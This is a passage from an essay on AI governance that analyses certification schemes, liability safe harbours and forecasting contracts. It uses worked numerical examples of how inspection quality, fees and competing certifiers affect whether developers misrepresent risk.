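Developers might accept inspection more readily if they got something in return. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, but not from lawsuits under other laws, such as consumer protection law. Ball also wants oversight to cover the whole company, because individual models change quickly.

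The protection is worth more to a developer that expects to be sued. Suppose releasing a system is worth $100 million, and serious misuse by a customer would cost the developer $2 billion in lawsuits. Without protection, a bluffer that puts the risk of misuse at 10% expects to pay $200 million, so it doesn't release its system. A competent assessor with a 1% risk expects to pay $20 million, so it releases its system. A certificate is therefore worth $100 million to the bluffer, which can now release its system, but only $20 million to the competent assessor, which would have released its system anyway.

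If the certifying body passes 90% of competent assessors and 20% of bluffers, applying is worth $18 million to a competent assessor and $20 million to a bluffer, before any fee. No fee can attract the competent assessor and keep the bluffer out. If the body passes only 5% of bluffers, applying is worth $5 million to a bluffer, and any fee between $5 million and $18 million deters the bluffer but still attracts the competent assessor. The decision to apply therefore reveals competence only if the inspection is good at detecting it. With a weak inspection, the exchange removes the penalty that had been keeping the bluffer out.

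Ball's proposal would let several bodies compete, so that different approaches can be tried against each other, and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Without these safeguards, a bluffer could apply to one body after another. If each of five bodies had an independent 20% chance of approving the bluffer, the chance of at least one approval would be 67%.

The case for the exchange is stronger where lawsuits deter little. In the earlier example of the ten-year lawsuit, the delay cut the bluffer's expected cost to about $21 million, so the bluffer would release its system with or without a certificate. Giving up the penalty would then not weaken screening, and even a mediocre inspection would be an improvement. But a developer that barely fears lawsuits has little reason to accept an inspection in exchange for protection from them. A legislature could keep part of the penalty by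 capping damages instead of abolishing them, and by withdrawing the protection from any developer that misled its certifying body.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices. They want it to leave no gap in liability. If it protects only the people who look for faults, more people can do that work, and the developer still has to pay for the harm its system causes.

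### Getting the uninformed to do no harm

A regulator that can find neither an informed rival nor a reliable inspector can still pursue a weaker goal. Sandroni's *At Least Do No Harm* (2014) describes a contract that an uninformed expert may accept but that gives it no reason to mislead anyone. According to Joshua Teitelbaum's review for Jotwell, the expert receives a fixed fee plus or minus an amount that depends on whether its forecast proves more or less accurate than the client's own earlier estimate. The formula is like that of Barreras and Riascos, with the client's estimate in place of the rival's.

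Suppose a regulator thinks the risk of a system failing a trial is 20%. It hires an assessor for a fixed fee of $1 million and pays $100 million per unit of improvement in squared error. If the assessor knows that the risk is 50%, it says so and expects to earn $10 million. An ignorant assessor can repeat the regulator's 20% and earn $1 million whatever happens. If it says 50% instead and the risk is really 20%, it loses $8 million on average. An ignorant assessor that judges by the worst case therefore repeats the regulator's figure. The regulator has wasted $1 million but is no worse informed.

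The regulator still can't tell whether an assessor that agrees with it is ignorant or has confirmed that the risk is 20%. The contract also assumes that ignorant assessors fear the worst, which Teitelbaum finds reasonable for someone with no idea of the true probability. But an assessor that is wrongly certain the risk is 1% will say 1%, and the regulator may believe it.

The contract suits a hired assessor better than a developer, because a developer can gain more from a licence than from an accurate forecast. If a developer knows that its risk is 20% but will get a licence worth $100 million only by stating 5%, the lie costs it an average of 0.15², or 0.0225 units. The regulator would have to value each unit at more than about $4.4 billion for the developer to lose money by lying. An outside assessor with no stake in the licence would lose money by lying even at $100 million per unit.
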